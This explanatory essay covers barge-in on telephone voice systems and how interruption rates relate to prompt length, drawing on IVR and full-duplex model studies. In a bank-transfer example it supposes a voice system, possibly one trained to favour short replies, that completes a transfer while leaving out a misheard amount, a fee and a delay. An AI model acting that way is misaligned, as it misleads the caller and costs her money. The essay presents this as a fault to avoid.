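# Interruptions of long spoken prompts as evidence for brevity, and when brevity leaves out what callers need

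## Barge-in, spoken prompts and the content a caller needs

A telephone voice system talks to callers and acts on what they say or key in. The older type, interactive voice response (IVR), plays recorded or synthesized messages and takes key presses or a limited set of spoken answers. Many newer systems run on speech-to-speech models, AI models that take in audio and produce audio directly and can hold an open conversation. Designers call what a system says to the caller, especially to get a reply, a prompt. (People who build language models use the same word for the written text a model receives; "system instruction" is a clearer name for that.)

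Callers often start to answer before a prompt has ended, by speaking or pressing a key so that the system stops and listens. This is called barge-in. If designers read each barge-in as a complaint about length, they may shorten the prompts or, where a system learns from a score, lower the score whenever a caller cuts in. Whether callers benefit depends on which words are cut. They lose little without a cheerful greeting, but saving a few seconds does not make up for missing a fee or the chance to correct a wrong amount.

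### Why length costs more in speech

Reading and listening speeds are closer together than designers used to think. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. The rate for reading aloud was 183, and audiobooks run at 140 to 180. Older teaching material showed a much wider gap. For example, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Interactive Voice Response* (2008), a chapter on telephone interfaces, gives 350 to 500 words per minute as an easy reading speed and 175 to 225 for speech.

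On the newer figures, a 100-word prompt takes about 38 seconds to hear at 160 words per minute and 25 seconds to read. This moderate difference grows when a person wants only one item from the prompt. The reading researcher Carver estimated that people scan a page for a word at about 650 words per minute, so a reader could scan the same text in nine seconds, or less by stopping at the first match. A listener can't scan, because the items arrive one at a time, in the order and at the pace the system sets.

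Callers also have to remember spoken options while they compare them, whereas a menu on a screen stays visible. A caller who misses part of a message has to hear all of it again. Playing the speech faster helps up to a point. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a study of reading and listening rates, comprehension stays good up to about 275 words per minute. Dense material, such as amounts, names and dates, seems to need a slower pace. Brysbaert cites work that put the ideal rate for information-heavy radio news at 170 words per minute.

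The MIT chapter concludes that voice systems must be "brief, selective about content, and interruptible". They should include only data that is really necessary, so a system reading email aloud should leave out the routing details. This advice is sound, but it doesn't specify what a given caller needs.

### A call to the bank

Take an invented call. A customer phones her bank because her rent of $415 is due today. The bank's voice system greets her, then tells her that the bank records the call and that she is hearing an AI voice. She asks it to send four hundred and fifteen dollars to her landlord, Hill Street Rentals, by same-day transfer. The system takes the amount as four hundred and fifty. Its next prompt runs to 94 words:

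> "Thank you. I'd be delighted to help you with your transfer today. Let me just read that back to you so that we can be sure everything is right. You would like to send four hundred and fifty dollars to Hill Street Rentals from your checking account. There is a same-day fee of twelve dollars. Because this is the first time you have paid Hill Street Rentals, the money may not arrive until tomorrow. If all of that sounds good to you, please say yes, and I'll go ahead and take care of it."

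Repeating the amount and the payee is a **confirmation**, in which the system checks or repeats back what it understood so that the caller can correct it. Here it lets her catch the extra $35. The sentence about tomorrow is a **caveat**, a limit, risk, uncertainty or piece of safety advice that changes how she should use the answer. With rent due today, she might well choose another way to pay, and she would surely want to know this before paying extra for speed. The $12 fee is a **disclosure**, a fact that law or fair dealing requires the bank to tell her. The notices about the recording and the AI voice at the start of the call are also disclosures.

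Needed content means the confirmations, caveats and disclosures that a caller needs, or has a right to, in a given exchange. It depends on the caller. The words "from your checking account" add nothing to a confirmation if she has only one account, but they belong there if she has two and one is nearly empty.

At 160 words per minute, the prompt lasts 35 seconds, and most of it is padding. **Brevity** means cutting words the caller can do without. The bank could play this instead: "Four hundred and fifty dollars to Hill Street Rentals, plus a twelve-dollar same-day fee. It may not arrive until tomorrow. Send it?" This version takes 22 words and about eight seconds, and it keeps the confirmation, the caveat and the fee.

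Or the system could skip the question, make the transfer and say, "Done, your transfer is on its way." That takes under three seconds. The caller has no cue that anything is missing, so she has no reason to ask. She has now sent the wrong amount and paid a fee she never heard about, and she may be late with the rent. This is **evasion**, which means leaving out needed content while the answer still sounds complete. It does not require intent to deceive. A hurried scriptwriter or a model whose training rewarded short replies could produce that sentence.

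Timing a prompt doesn't show whether it is brief or evasive, since both brevity and evasion make it shorter. Cutting the prompt from 94 words to 22 saves the caller 27 seconds, while cutting it further to 7 words saves less than six more seconds and removes all the content the caller needs.

### How a barge-in works

Suppose the bank plays the long version and the caller says "yes" right after "twelve dollars", about 21 seconds in.

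To detect an interruption, the system has to listen while it plays a prompt. According to Nuance's *Using barge-in*, documentation for a commercial speech platform, the platform turns barge-in off automatically when the audio channel cannot carry sound both ways at once. The prompt also leaks back into the incoming signal as echo. The system can subtract most of that echo because it has the prompt's audio, but some remains, especially early in a call. Nuance's platform therefore raises its noise floor, the loudness a sound must exceed to count as possible speech, during the first prompt and then lowers it again. As a result, it may not detect a soft-spoken caller who answers very early.

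Next the system has to decide whether the sound is speech, which is harder than detecting a key press. According to Avaya's *Barge-in*, a 2006 page from an IVR manual, the system detects key presses immediately but takes a few seconds longer to tell valid speech from a cough or a sneeze. W3C, the standards body for the web, recommends stopping the prompt as soon as the system can reliably tell that the input is speech. Callers who think the system has not heard them tend to stop and start again, and the recognizer then has to handle the stutter.

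Then the prompt stops and the system interprets what the caller said. An older IVR does this by matching the reply against a grammar, the set of answers it accepts at that point. Timing can make interpretation harder. In the MIT chapter's example, a reply that comes just after the second menu item begins could be a late answer to the first item or a very quick answer to the second. The bank customer's "yes" is similarly ambiguous. She may be agreeing to the fee, the amount, or the whole transfer, which the system has not yet asked her to approve. If the system takes her "yes" as final consent, it will send the money before she hears that it may arrive late.

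Nuance lets designers place markers in a prompt to track how far a caller gets. When the caller barges in, the system can log the last marker reached and how long ago the caller reached it. Nuance's sample code does this for an advertisement in a baseball-scores service, counting the ad as heard if the caller reached the end or got at least five seconds into it. A bank could use the same method to log whether callers heard its caveats.

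### What may interrupt

VoiceXML 2.0, a W3C markup language for telephone dialogues, defines two standard barge-in modes. In "speech" mode, any speech or key press stops the prompt, whether or not it makes sense as an answer. In "hotword" mode, the prompt continues until the caller says or keys in something that completely matches the grammar, and the system ignores everything else. Nuance splits the second mode in two. Its "selective" mode waits for a chosen word or phrase of any length, such as "I'd like to exit, please", while its "hotword" mode also requires the phrase to last between a minimum and a maximum time.

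The designer can also switch barge-in off. The caller must then wait for the prompt to end, and under the W3C rules the system does not save what she says while it plays. W3C recommends switching barge-in off when the caller must hear all of a warning, legal notice or advertisement. Nuance also lets designers switch it off for only the opening seconds of a prompt.

A caller can still miss a prompt that has barge-in switched off. Systems often queue several prompts, and under the W3C rules a barge-in on any one of them cancels all the later ones, including those with barge-in switched off. If the bank queues its recording notice after the greeting and the customer talks over the greeting, she never hears the notice.

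These settings also determine what the system records as an interruption. With barge-in off, it records none, even if every caller talks over the prompt. In hotword mode, it doesn't count a caller who says "oh, come on". Avaya's manual also suggests encouraging callers to barge in by ending each menu option with "now" and pausing for 1 to 1.5 seconds.

### Overlapping talk in current models

Many speech-to-speech systems handle interruptions in much the same way. OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime conversations* describes how a speech detector picks up the user's voice, the server cancels the reply in progress and a new reply begins. The unplayed part of the old reply is removed from the conversation history, so that the model has a record of where the user interrupted. On some connections the developer's software must do this. If it doesn't, the history keeps sentences the user never heard,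 and the model may continue as though the user had heard them. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* covers the detector's settings, including a loudness threshold and a switch for whether speech interrupts the reply.

Full-duplex models, which listen and speak at the same time, can work without the separate detector. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced one for ChatGPT's voice mode, and in September 2026 the company offered it to developers for uses including phone agents. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) promotes the use of a single model to process incoming and outgoing audio together.

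Such a model has to identify the kind of overlap. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), a report on one full-duplex system, lists four kinds: a real interruption ("Wait, I want to..."), a backchannel (a murmur of attention such as "uh-huh"), a remark to someone else in the room, and background speech or noise. Only the first should stop the model. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) applies the same rule, but following it proved difficult. After a backchannel, the paper's own system resumed its earlier reply in 24% of cases, compared with 80% for a rival model.

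Commercial models reliably stop when interrupted, but they also often stop when they should keep talking. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan et al., 2026) tested four of them in simulated conversations. All four stopped in every interruption test, but they took 1.6 to 2.4 seconds, compared with the target of roughly 0.2 seconds set in *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026). They kept talking in only 57 to 73% of the tests where they should have. Each unnecessary stop can be logged as a false barge-in, an interruption the caller did not intend.

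Dong and colleagues also ran tests in which the user's overlapping remark called for a shorter version of the answer. Across the models tested, including open-source ones, the model correctly kept talking in about 85% of these tests, but it then shortened its answer in only 4.5% of the cases where it kept talking.

### The barge-in rate and its denominator

The barge-in rate is the share of prompts, utterances or calls in which the system records a barge-in. These are different measures, so a reported rate means little unless its author says which one was used.

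In a hypothetical example, the bank receives ten calls with six prompts each, for a total of 60. Callers speak or press keys 40 times, and each time counts as one utterance. Twelve of the utterances are barge-ins, each on a different prompt.

| Share of | All 12 in four calls | The 12 spread over all ten calls | All 12 in four calls, plus 20 short prompts that nobody interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
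| Prompts | 12 of 60 = 20% | 12 of 60 = 20% | 12 of 80 = 15% |
| Utterances | 12 of 40 = 30% | 12 of 40 = 30% | 12 of 40 = 30% |
| Calls | 4 of 10 = 40% | 10 of 10 = 100% | 4 of 10 = 40% |

The rate per call depends heavily on whether a few impatient people do most of the interrupting. The rate per prompt is easy to change without helping anyone. In the last column, the bank has added 20 remarks like "Thanks" and "One moment", and its rate has dropped by a quarter although callers behaved the same way.

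Interruptions are also hard to count in full-duplex conversations, which are not divided into turns. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes software that splits GPT‑Live's overlapping talk into separate messages for the screen, the logs and the analytics. The software is designed to prioritize keeping the assistant's reply coherent on screen, even when the user speaks in the middle of it. Another company could reasonably split the same conversation differently and count a different number of interruptions.

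Longer prompts also give callers more time to interrupt, whatever denominator is used for the interruption rate. A caller has 35 seconds to barge in on the bank's long prompt, about eight on the brief one and under three on "Done, your transfer is on its way."

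## When callers interrupt and what an interruption shows

Callers tend to wait for particular moments in a prompt before interrupting, and those moments are some of the best evidence about why people interrupt a machine.

### Turn-taking theory

In 1974 three sociologists, Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson, published an account of how people in conversation settle who speaks next. Speakers build their turns out of units, which may be sentences, clauses, phrases or single words. Once a unit is complete, the listener can tell what the speaker wants from them, and a change of speaker becomes possible. This point is known as a transition-relevance place. The speaker can choose who goes next, for example by asking a particular person a question. Otherwise a listener can self-select by starting to speak.

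These rules are norms that people can break, and others usually notice when they do. But a listener who starts talking at the end of a unit hasn't broken any rule, even if the speaker was about to go on.

Some overlap is normal when people talk to each other. *User Interfaces for Voice Applications*, a 1994 chapter on designing telephone speech systems, cites an analysis by Karis and Dobroth of 50 calls between customers and service representatives. Simultaneous speech occurred in 14.4% of the customers' utterances and 12.1% of the representatives', and it rarely disrupted the conversation. Few designers would take the representatives' overlaps as evidence that the customers were talking for too long.

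Heins, Franzke and colleagues (1997), in *Turn-Taking as a Design Principle for Barge-In in Spoken Language Systems*, asked whether callers treat a machine's prompts in the same way. One of their prompts was "To confirm say OKAY, to cancel say cancel." A caller who wants to confirm knows what to say as soon as she has heard "OKAY", so turn-taking theory predicts that she will answer between the two halves. A caller who knows the prompt by heart and only wants to save time has no reason to wait that long, and can say "OKAY" over its opening words.

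### An experiment with twenty first-time users

Heins and colleagues at US WEST, an American telephone company, tested a voice version of a call-blocking service named Do Not Disturb. Its menus gave callers a keyword to say for each option. The researchers recruited 20 adults aged 26 to 65, none of whom had used the service or any speech recognition system. Each spent 60 to 90 minutes in a laboratory made to look like a living room and worked through 18 to 20 tasks, such as recording a name or changing the hours when the service blocked calls. The researchers told only half of them that they could talk over the prompts. They videotaped the sessions and noted where in the prompt each reply began.

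Both groups started to interrupt almost at once, after an average of 3.6 interactions for people who had been told they could and 3.5 for those who had not. Over the whole session, the told group interrupted in 50% of their utterances and the not-told group in 42%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people. The not-told group may also have learned during the session that they could interrupt, because whenever the system detected no reply, it played a reminder saying so.

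The 20 users barged in 872 times, in 46% of their interactions with the system. Of those barge-ins, 788 began at a phrase boundary, 589 of them right after the keyword that the user went on to say and 199 at a later boundary. The other 84 came in the middle of a phrase. Nobody interrupted before hearing the keyword, even though each user heard the confirmation prompt about sixteen times, often enough to learn it.

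This fits turn-taking theory closely. Heins and colleagues go further and conclude that the wish to interrupt is more deeply rooted than a wish for speed. Their data do rule out the possibility that callers were reciting a familiar answer without listening. But callers could still have been trying to save time, since a user who answers right after her keyword skips the rest of the prompt. The prompts may also have encouraged users to wait, because they told users exactly what to say, and 97% of the spoken replies used the words offered. People who plan to repeat a word have a reason to hear it first, although that reason should weaken by the sixteenth time.

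The timing of these interruptions weakens their link to prompt length. The service's main menu offered "turn on", "schedules", "emergency status" and "personal options", in that order. If users answer as soon as they hear their choice, everyone who wants one of the first three will barge in, and only those who want the last will hear the full menu. Halving the words in each option would save all of them time, but the same people would still barge in. The system also offered shorter prompts, but very few of these frequent interrupters switched to them.

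Designers can apparently raise or lower the number of interruptions by changing only the pauses in a prompt. *User Interfaces for Voice Applications* describes an automated billing service for collect calls, which Bossemeyer and Schwab studied in 1990. Customers kept answering before the system was ready to listen, consistently at one brief pause in the prompt, which they took as an invitation to speak. When the designers shortened the pause, customers became much more likely to wait for the end. Avaya's advice to pause after each menu option uses the same effect to encourage callers to speak.

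Some of Heins and colleagues' users interrupted before they had heard enough. When they repeated a task, they got lost in the menus and had to back out and listen to the options again. Several said afterward that they had interrupted before hearing all the options because they wrongly believed they knew the system well enough. The researchers give no count of these cases, and they hadn't asked anyone to work quickly, so the size of the problem is unknown.

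The confirmation prompt is a good test of whether callers needed the words they didn't hear. A user who said "OKAY" after the first half never heard how to cancel, but she needed those instructions only if the system had misheard her schedule.

### How often callers interrupt in live services

The 46% comes from a laboratory, where people had tasks to complete and nothing at stake. Heins and colleagues report that it is consistent with the rates Basson and colleagues found in 1995 in a field trial called Money Talks. *The money talks interactive speech technology assessment* (Springer, Basson and colleagues, 1995) describes the trial, which the telephone company NYNEX ran with ordinary callers to a financial information line. It was a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person did some of the machine's work. The researchers identified barge-in as "a strong requirement" for callers. This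 supports letting people interrupt, but it doesn't establish how much a prompt should contain.

Older research covers interruption by keypad, including a 1991 study by Stuart, Desurvire and Dews of callers who cut prompts short on touch-tone systems. Heins and colleagues distinguished that study from their own work because habits formed with a keypad may not carry over to speech. Keypad systems also don't have to tell speech from noise to detect an interruption, so interruption counts from the two kinds of system are hard to compare.

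Published figures from commercial lines are scarce. In *Caller response timing patterns in spoken dialog systems*, Witt (2012) used data from live commercial systems to model how long callers take to reply after a prompt has finished. The delays cluster around a single peak and depend on the type of question. This helps designers decide how long the system should wait before prompting again, but it covers only callers who let the prompt finish. *SpokenUS* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) cites a later paper, Witt (2015), for the figure that callers barge in on up to 25% of a spoken dialogue system's responses.

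A system's settings can affect the rate of interruption more than its callers do. In *Continuously Predicting and Processing Barge-in During a Live Spoken Dialogue Task*, Selfridge, Arizmendi and colleagues (2013) ran two systems over the same weeks on a public line that gives out bus times in Pittsburgh. Callers barged in on 27% of calls to the system that switched barge-in off at a few points where early tests had shown trouble, and on 54% of calls to the system that allowed it throughout. Because the systems shared a line and a period, a difference in callers' patience is unlikely to explain the gap.

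### Whether experience makes callers interrupt more

Designers often assume that regular callers interrupt because they already know the prompts. *User Interfaces for Voice Applications* states that experienced users want to be able to bypass the instructions, though it gives no interruption data for them. Heins and colleagues, who studied only new users, also expected the barge-in rate to rise with practice. If the designers' assumption were generally true, a high barge-in rate would at least suggest that many callers no longer needed the prompts.

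Komatani, Kawahara and Okuno (2007), in *Analyzing Temporal Transition of Real User's Behaviors in a Spoken Dialogue System*, analyzed 7,988 calls that the public made over 34 months to a phone system for Kyoto bus information. Callers named a stop, a destination or a route, and the system repeated each item back before telling them how far away the bus was. The system logged the phone number for most calls, so the researchers could follow individual callers. It did not log interruptions directly, so they counted an interruption, or barge-in, whenever a prompt had not played to its end.

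Twelve people had used the line more than 50 times. Their average barge-in rates ran from 0.04 to 0.74. (The paper defines this rate as a share of the person's calls in one place and as a share of utterances in another.) To see how each rate changed, the researchers fitted a curve to the caller's running average,

f(x) = c − a · exp(−bx),

where x is the fraction of the caller's history that has passed, c is the level at which the rate settles, b is how quickly it gets there, and a is how far it has to climb. The change over the caller's whole history is f(1) − f(0).

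The rate rose steeply for three of the twelve most practiced callers on the line. For two of them it went from about zero to 0.60 and 0.74, and for the third from 0.02 to 0.49. A fourth caller averaged 0.71 with no sign of a rise. The other eight still let most prompts finish, with averages between 0.04 and 0.23 and no increase of more than 0.10.

The method could also have missed callers who interrupted less over time. The researchers required a to be zero or more, so with a positive b the curve can rise or stay flat but can't fall, and these callers would appear unchanged. Twelve people on one bus line are too few to show how common any of these patterns is, but they are enough to show that experience doesn't reliably lead to interruption.

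Komatani and colleagues suspect that early trouble with the speech recognizer matters more. Callers whose speech was often misrecognized at first tended to listen to every prompt to the end. On this view, a low barge-in rate may reflect caution rather than satisfaction with the prompts' length. But recognition can't be the whole explanation. The system correctly recognized 94% of utterances from the start for each of two of the twelve callers, yet one had a barge-in rate of 0.74 and the other 0.04.

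### False barge-ins

Across all callers, barge-ins made up 26.8% of the utterances on the Kyoto line (7,940 of 29,580). The system recognized the content words correctly in 49.6% of barge-ins, compared with 82.8% of utterances made after the prompt had ended.

Komatani and colleagues then sorted the barge-ins by how often the caller barged in overall. Komatani and Okuno (2010) repeated the analysis in *Online Error Detection of Barge-In Utterances by Using Individual Users' Utterance Histories* after removing the developer's test calls and calls without a recorded number.

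| Caller's barge-in rate (share of utterances) | Barge-ins, 2007 analysis | Recognized correctly, 2007 | Recognized correctly, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 2,157 | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1,794 | 48.0% | 19.6% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2,482 | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1,453 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Above 0.8 | 54 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| All callers | 7,940 | 49.6% | 45.6% |

In the cleaned data, the system understood fewer than one in five barge-ins from callers below 0.4, but about two in three from those between 0.4 and 0.8. If the callers below 0.4 had meant to interrupt, the system should have understood them about as often as it did other callers. It is more likely that much of what the system logged was never meant as an interruption. Callers below 0.4 account for about 45% of all barge-ins in the cleaned data.

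The researchers name several causes. The system mistook background noise, breathing and whispering for speech, and many people called from mobile phones in crowded places. It could also split one hesitant answer in two, respond to the first half, and then treat the second half as an interruption. The few callers with interruption rates above 0.8 were mostly in such heavy noise that nearly every prompt stopped, and they gave up on the service.

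Poor recognition is only indirect evidence that a barge-in was noise, because a system can also fail to recognize the speech of someone who really did interrupt. In the US WEST experiment, 32 of the 35 replies with false starts, hesitations or repetitions overlapped a prompt, and halting speech is harder to recognize. Cause and effect might also be reversed, with callers giving up on interrupting because the system kept misrecognizing them. Komatani and Okuno's confidence scores, which estimate how likely each recognition result is to be correct, give the noise explanation some support. The score was below 0.4 for 2,533 of the 7,193 barge-ins, and none of those results was correct, so about a third of the barge-ins gave the system nothing it could use, whatever their cause.

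The Pittsburgh line had the same problem. Selfridge and colleagues found that the more restrictive system failed to understand 46% of the barge-ins it detected. They calculated that the figure for the system that allowed barge-in everywhere would have been 64% if it had stopped for every sound its detector classified as speech. They attribute most false barge-ins to background speech, such as a television.

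*Duplex Conversation* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a more extreme figure from past calls to Alibaba's customer-service telephone agents in China. At that time, the system assumed that a caller wanted to cut in whenever it recognized words with confidence above a threshold while the agent was talking. Only 11% of the interruptions detected this way were real. The other 89% came from callers greeting the agent or murmuring along, noise and other voices, echoes of the agent's own voice, or the last word of a caller's sentence after the agent had replied too soon.

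That 11% describes one rule on one company's calls, and a better detector can perform much better. To replace the rule, Lin and colleagues built a model that uses the sound of the speech as well as the words. On test recordings, 91% of the interruptions it reported were real, and it caught 86% of the real ones. A company that switched detectors this way could see its barge-in rate fall sharply within a week. If it had also shortened its prompts that week, it might well credit the shorter prompts for the drop.

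Murmurs of attention are especially misleading, because they often mean "go on". For *Everything Counts* (2025), Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář recorded people in Brittany using ChatGPT's advanced voice mode at home. One of them, given the name Emma, has lost her central vision and was using a voice agent for the first time. She wanted it to read a newspaper aloud. As she would with a person, she acknowledged what it said with a "oui", a "d'accord" or a "voilà". Five times the agent broke off in the next sentence, usually commented on her remark, and then carried on. A whispered "oui" did not stop it.

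When the agent offered Emma a summary, she told it that she wanted the whole text. A log of this conversation would still show five interruptions in a few minutes. Emma spoke in the gaps between the agent's sentences, where turn-taking theory would expect a listener to speak, but the software took a moment to react, so the log would place her interruptions after the next sentence had begun.

After the fifth time, she twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue, as people do after a slip, and from then on she chose her words to avoid making the agent stop. Her barge-in rate would have improved, although the agent was no better and its answers no shorter. This is a close reading of one person's conversation from a set of 11 recordings, so it can't show how often the problem arises. The agent also appears to have relied on a simple speech detector, though the newer commercial models that Dong and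 colleagues tested often stopped needlessly too.

### Why callers interrupt on purpose

Even callers who interrupt deliberately can do so for different reasons. Lee and colleagues built a dataset of simulated callers and gave each barge-in one of three motives, adapting an earlier classification of turn-taking by Khouzaimi, Laroche and Lefèvre.

- **Correcting an error.** The system begins to confirm a booking for two people, and the caller says that it should be three.
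- **Seeking clarification.** The system describes a place as nearby, and the caller asks for the address.
- **Having heard enough.** The system begins to report that the booking was successful, and the caller says thank you.

Lee and colleagues call the last of these "efficiency". Their dataset doesn't show how often each motive occurs among real callers, because the interruptions are artificial. The researchers picked a quarter of the exchanges at random, assigned each a motive and a style of reply from seven equally likely combinations, and had a language model write the interruption wherever one seemed to fit. Three of the seven combinations involved having heard enough, and each of the other two motives appeared in two, so the mix reflects the design. When people checked a sample of 20 interruptions, they judged 83% to be appropriate in context, which suggests that all three motives are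 believable.

The motives call for different changes to a prompt. Suppose the bank's system says "You would like to send four hundred and fifty dollars", and the customer breaks in with "No, four hundred and *fifteen*." She interrupted because hearing the amount let her catch the error. If the bank removed the amount from the prompt, this interruption would disappear from the log and the wrong sum would go to her landlord. This kind of barge-in is a reason to improve recognition or confirm the amount earlier.

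If a caller interrupts a bank's recorded prompt when it mentions a fee to ask "Twelve dollars for what?", she wants more information or a clearer version of what she just heard. The bank might reasonably make the sentence about the fee longer.

An interruption gives the bank a reason to consider a shorter prompt only when the caller has heard enough. In menus, this may well be the usual reason for real interruptions. Most barge-ins in the US WEST experiment came right after the keyword, when a user has what she needs to choose. Designers who trimmed menus after seeing callers talk over them therefore had some reason to do so, at least where the interruptions were real.

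But callers can hear enough to reply without hearing everything they need. The bank's customer can say "yes" as soon as she hears the fee, because by then she can guess the question. She hasn't yet heard that the money may not arrive until tomorrow, so she can't have judged that information to be unimportant. Her "yes" shows only that she had heard enough to answer. To learn whether the rest of the prompt was useless, the bank would have to check, for instance, whether customers who answered early called back about late payments more often than those who listened to the end.

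Cutting words that come after the point where a caller interrupts saves her no time, because she has already skipped them. In the example, the customer spoke about 21 seconds into a 35-second prompt and talked over the caveat about tomorrow, so removing it would not have saved her a second. She would have been helped by hearing the fee sooner, without the bank first saying that it was delighted to serve her and that it was about to read everything back. Cutting the caveat saves time only for customers who listen to the whole prompt, and their silence is not evidence of whether they could do without the caveat.

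## What happened when prompts were made shorter

Several common ways of shortening prompts save time without removing anything the caller needs. Some also help callers who interrupt by moving the words they are waiting for closer to the start.

### Ways to save words

Spoken lists often repeat words that listeners could fill in for themselves. *Designing SpeechActs* (Yankelovich, Levow and Marx, 1995) describes a remedy called tapered presentation. SpeechActs, an experimental phone service at Sun Microsystems, read out email, calendar entries, weather forecasts and stock prices. It used a full sentence for the first stock in a list, "Sun is trading at 32, up 1/2 since yesterday." For the next, it dropped "trading" and "since yesterday", leaving "SGI is at 23, down 1/4". In a portfolio of ten stocks, dropping these words after the first stock saves 27 words, or about ten seconds at 160 words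 per minute, without losing any information.

A system can leave out instructions until a caller needs them. In *Writing Effective Prompts*, a 2003 chapter on speech systems, Kotelly starts with the question "When do you plan to arrive?" If the system can't interpret the answer, it asks again for a date and adds an example such as "January 29th". Giving the example at the start would make every caller listen to help that only some of them need. SpeechActs also added help as errors repeated. Its first error message was "What did you say?" and its fifth was "Still no luck. Wait for the prompt tone before speaking." Users had complained about an earlier version that gave the same reply to every error.

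Designers can also write two versions of a prompt, a long one for newcomers and a short one for practiced callers. Lewis and Sadowski (2002), in *Categorized speech-based interfaces*, an IBM patent application, call these "full" and "tapered" prompts. In Kotelly's example, "Is that correct? Yes or no?" can be shortened to "Is that correct?" once a caller has answered a few such questions. The designer has to decide who counts as practiced. A system can use evidence from the current call, keep track of returning callers, or let callers choose, as the US WEST call-blocking service did.

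Reordering a message can save callers time even if the message stays almost as long. Kotelly rewrote a 28-word flight announcement that gave the airport, date, gate and terminal before the departure time and the words "on time". The new version is only three words shorter, but it begins "Flight 534 is scheduled to depart on time", so a caller who just wants to know whether to hurry gets her answer after about three seconds instead of ten.

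### Putting the question first

The same reordering can help when a prompt asks for a reply. *Using Natural Language Conventions in the User Interface Design* (Brems, Rabin and Waggett, 1995) describes four experiments with an automated operator service, aimed at finding one prompt to suit both novices and experts. The resulting prompt asked a leading question, paused briefly and then listed the words a caller could say. Barge-in lets an expert answer during the pause and skip the list, while a novice can wait to hear it. People replied quickly and accurately and rated the interface highly. The same structure also worked when the system failed to recognize the first answer and had to ask again.

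Prompts that start with a question can work badly for callers who don't know what they can ask for. For *Two Studies of Open vs. Directed Dialog Strategies in Spoken Dialog Systems* (2003), Witt and Williams diverted live calls from an electronics company's support line to test systems. One version asked "What can I help you with?", waited 2.5 seconds and then listed four services. Another gave only the list. After a plain greeting, 31% of callers who heard the question first gave enough information in their first reply to route the call, compared with 47% of those who heard only the list. The list alone also did better after two longer greetings. Between 18% and 36% of callers who heard the question first were clearly confused and said things like "Hello?", compared with 2 to 4% of those who heard only the list.

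Results were different on a phone company's human resources line, where the callers were employees who knew roughly what the service did. There, 73% gave a usable first reply to an open question followed by a pause and examples, compared with 71% for a menu. When the first reply to the open question failed, a more specific second prompt worked better than the open question had. Callers who failed with the menu did worse on the second attempt, and Witt and Williams suggest this was because repeating the menu gave them no new information. The question-first groups on the support line were small, at 44 to 60 calls each, but the gap appeared under all three greetings. A short opening question seems to suit people who already know what they want to say.

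### The SpeechActs redesign

Yankelovich and colleagues tested SpeechActs with three groups of three traveling professionals, changing the system between groups. Two pilot users had tried it first. Each participant phoned in from a room furnished like a hotel room and worked through 22 tasks. Most tasks were hidden in email messages, such as a colleague's request for tomorrow's weather in Pittsburgh. Three of the system's developers did the same tasks for comparison.

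Every user complained about the slow pace, and most thought the system gave too much feedback. Almost all wanted to interrupt by voice, but they had to press a key to stop the speech. The researchers responded by cutting words, removing whole prompts and including feedback in what the system said next.

| Group | Average utterances | Average minutes | Seconds per utterance (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
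| First | 74 | 18.67 | 15.1 |
| Second | 63 | 16.33 | 15.6 |
| Third | 62 | 15.00 | 14.5 |
| Developers | 43 | 12.33 | 17.2 |

The third group finished about a fifth faster than the first, mostly because it needed fewer utterances. At the first group's pace, the third group's 62 utterances would have taken 15.6 minutes, so the lower count accounts for about three of the 3.7 minutes saved. The time per utterance hardly changed, so shorter prompts saved little time by making each exchange quicker.

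Some utterances probably disappeared because the researchers removed questions that users had to answer, which is a kind of brevity. Others may have disappeared because the researchers fixed the confusing way messages were numbered. The first version called a user's first new email "number 8" if seven old ones came before it, but users expected new messages to start at one.

The redesign also added words. After sending a reply, users didn't know it was their turn to speak again, so the researchers tried a tone, which didn't help, and then the question "What now?", which did. With three people in each group and so many changes at once, the study can't show how much time the shorter prompts alone saved.

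### Rolandi's rule

In Speech Technology Magazine's *Rolandi's Razor*, the interface consultant Walter Rolandi proposes a general test for what a prompt may contain. He calls content unnecessary if it is "not functionally required to stimulate the desired user behavior". His example is a request for a four-digit PIN. The longest of his four candidate prompts uses 15 words to explain that the caller must give the number to reach her records, and the shortest is "State your PIN." He suggests playing each prompt to a separate group of people and comparing how many reply with four digits, and how quickly. If all four prompts do equally well, he recommends using the simplest.

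This experiment is hypothetical, but the rule addresses a real problem in many systems Rolandi had reviewed. Their prompts explained at length what the system could do and what to do if something went wrong. People seldom remember such explanations, and regular callers have to listen to them on every call.

The rule keeps any words that improve the replies, so it doesn't always favor the shortest prompt. Even words that ask for nothing may improve replies. On the electronics support line that Witt and Williams studied, 47% of callers gave a usable first reply when the menu followed a plain greeting, and 54% did when a short sound followed the greeting. The figure rose to 67% when the system also used 15 words to give its name and announce that the service had recently changed. The share of callers who stayed silent fell from 45% to 29%. The extra six seconds or so may have given people time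 to realize that they were talking to a machine. Witt and Williams don't report assigning calls at random, so differences between the callers could explain part of the rise. Still, cutting those 15 words as padding might well have made the line worse.

Rolandi's test is incomplete, however, because it counts only replies. If the bank wants a "yes" or "no" to the rent transfer, "Send it?" would get one faster than the 22-word version that keeps the confirmation, the fee and the caveat. If callers answered both prompts equally reliably, the rule would require cutting everything except the question.

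A caveat can be useful even if the caller doesn't respond to it. The customer who hears that her rent may be late might still say "yes", and then call her landlord. Neither of Rolandi's measures would capture this benefit. If the caveat makes her hesitate before answering, the prompt would even score worse because her reply comes later.

A designer could improve the test by also asking callers afterward how much they had sent, what the fee was and when the money would arrive. Kotelly offers a better rule, which is to tell callers only what they need to decide well. Under that rule, the prompt would keep the fee and the caveat. The rule is harder to apply, because the designer has to work out what the decision depends on instead of timing the answers.

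### Short answers from a voice assistant

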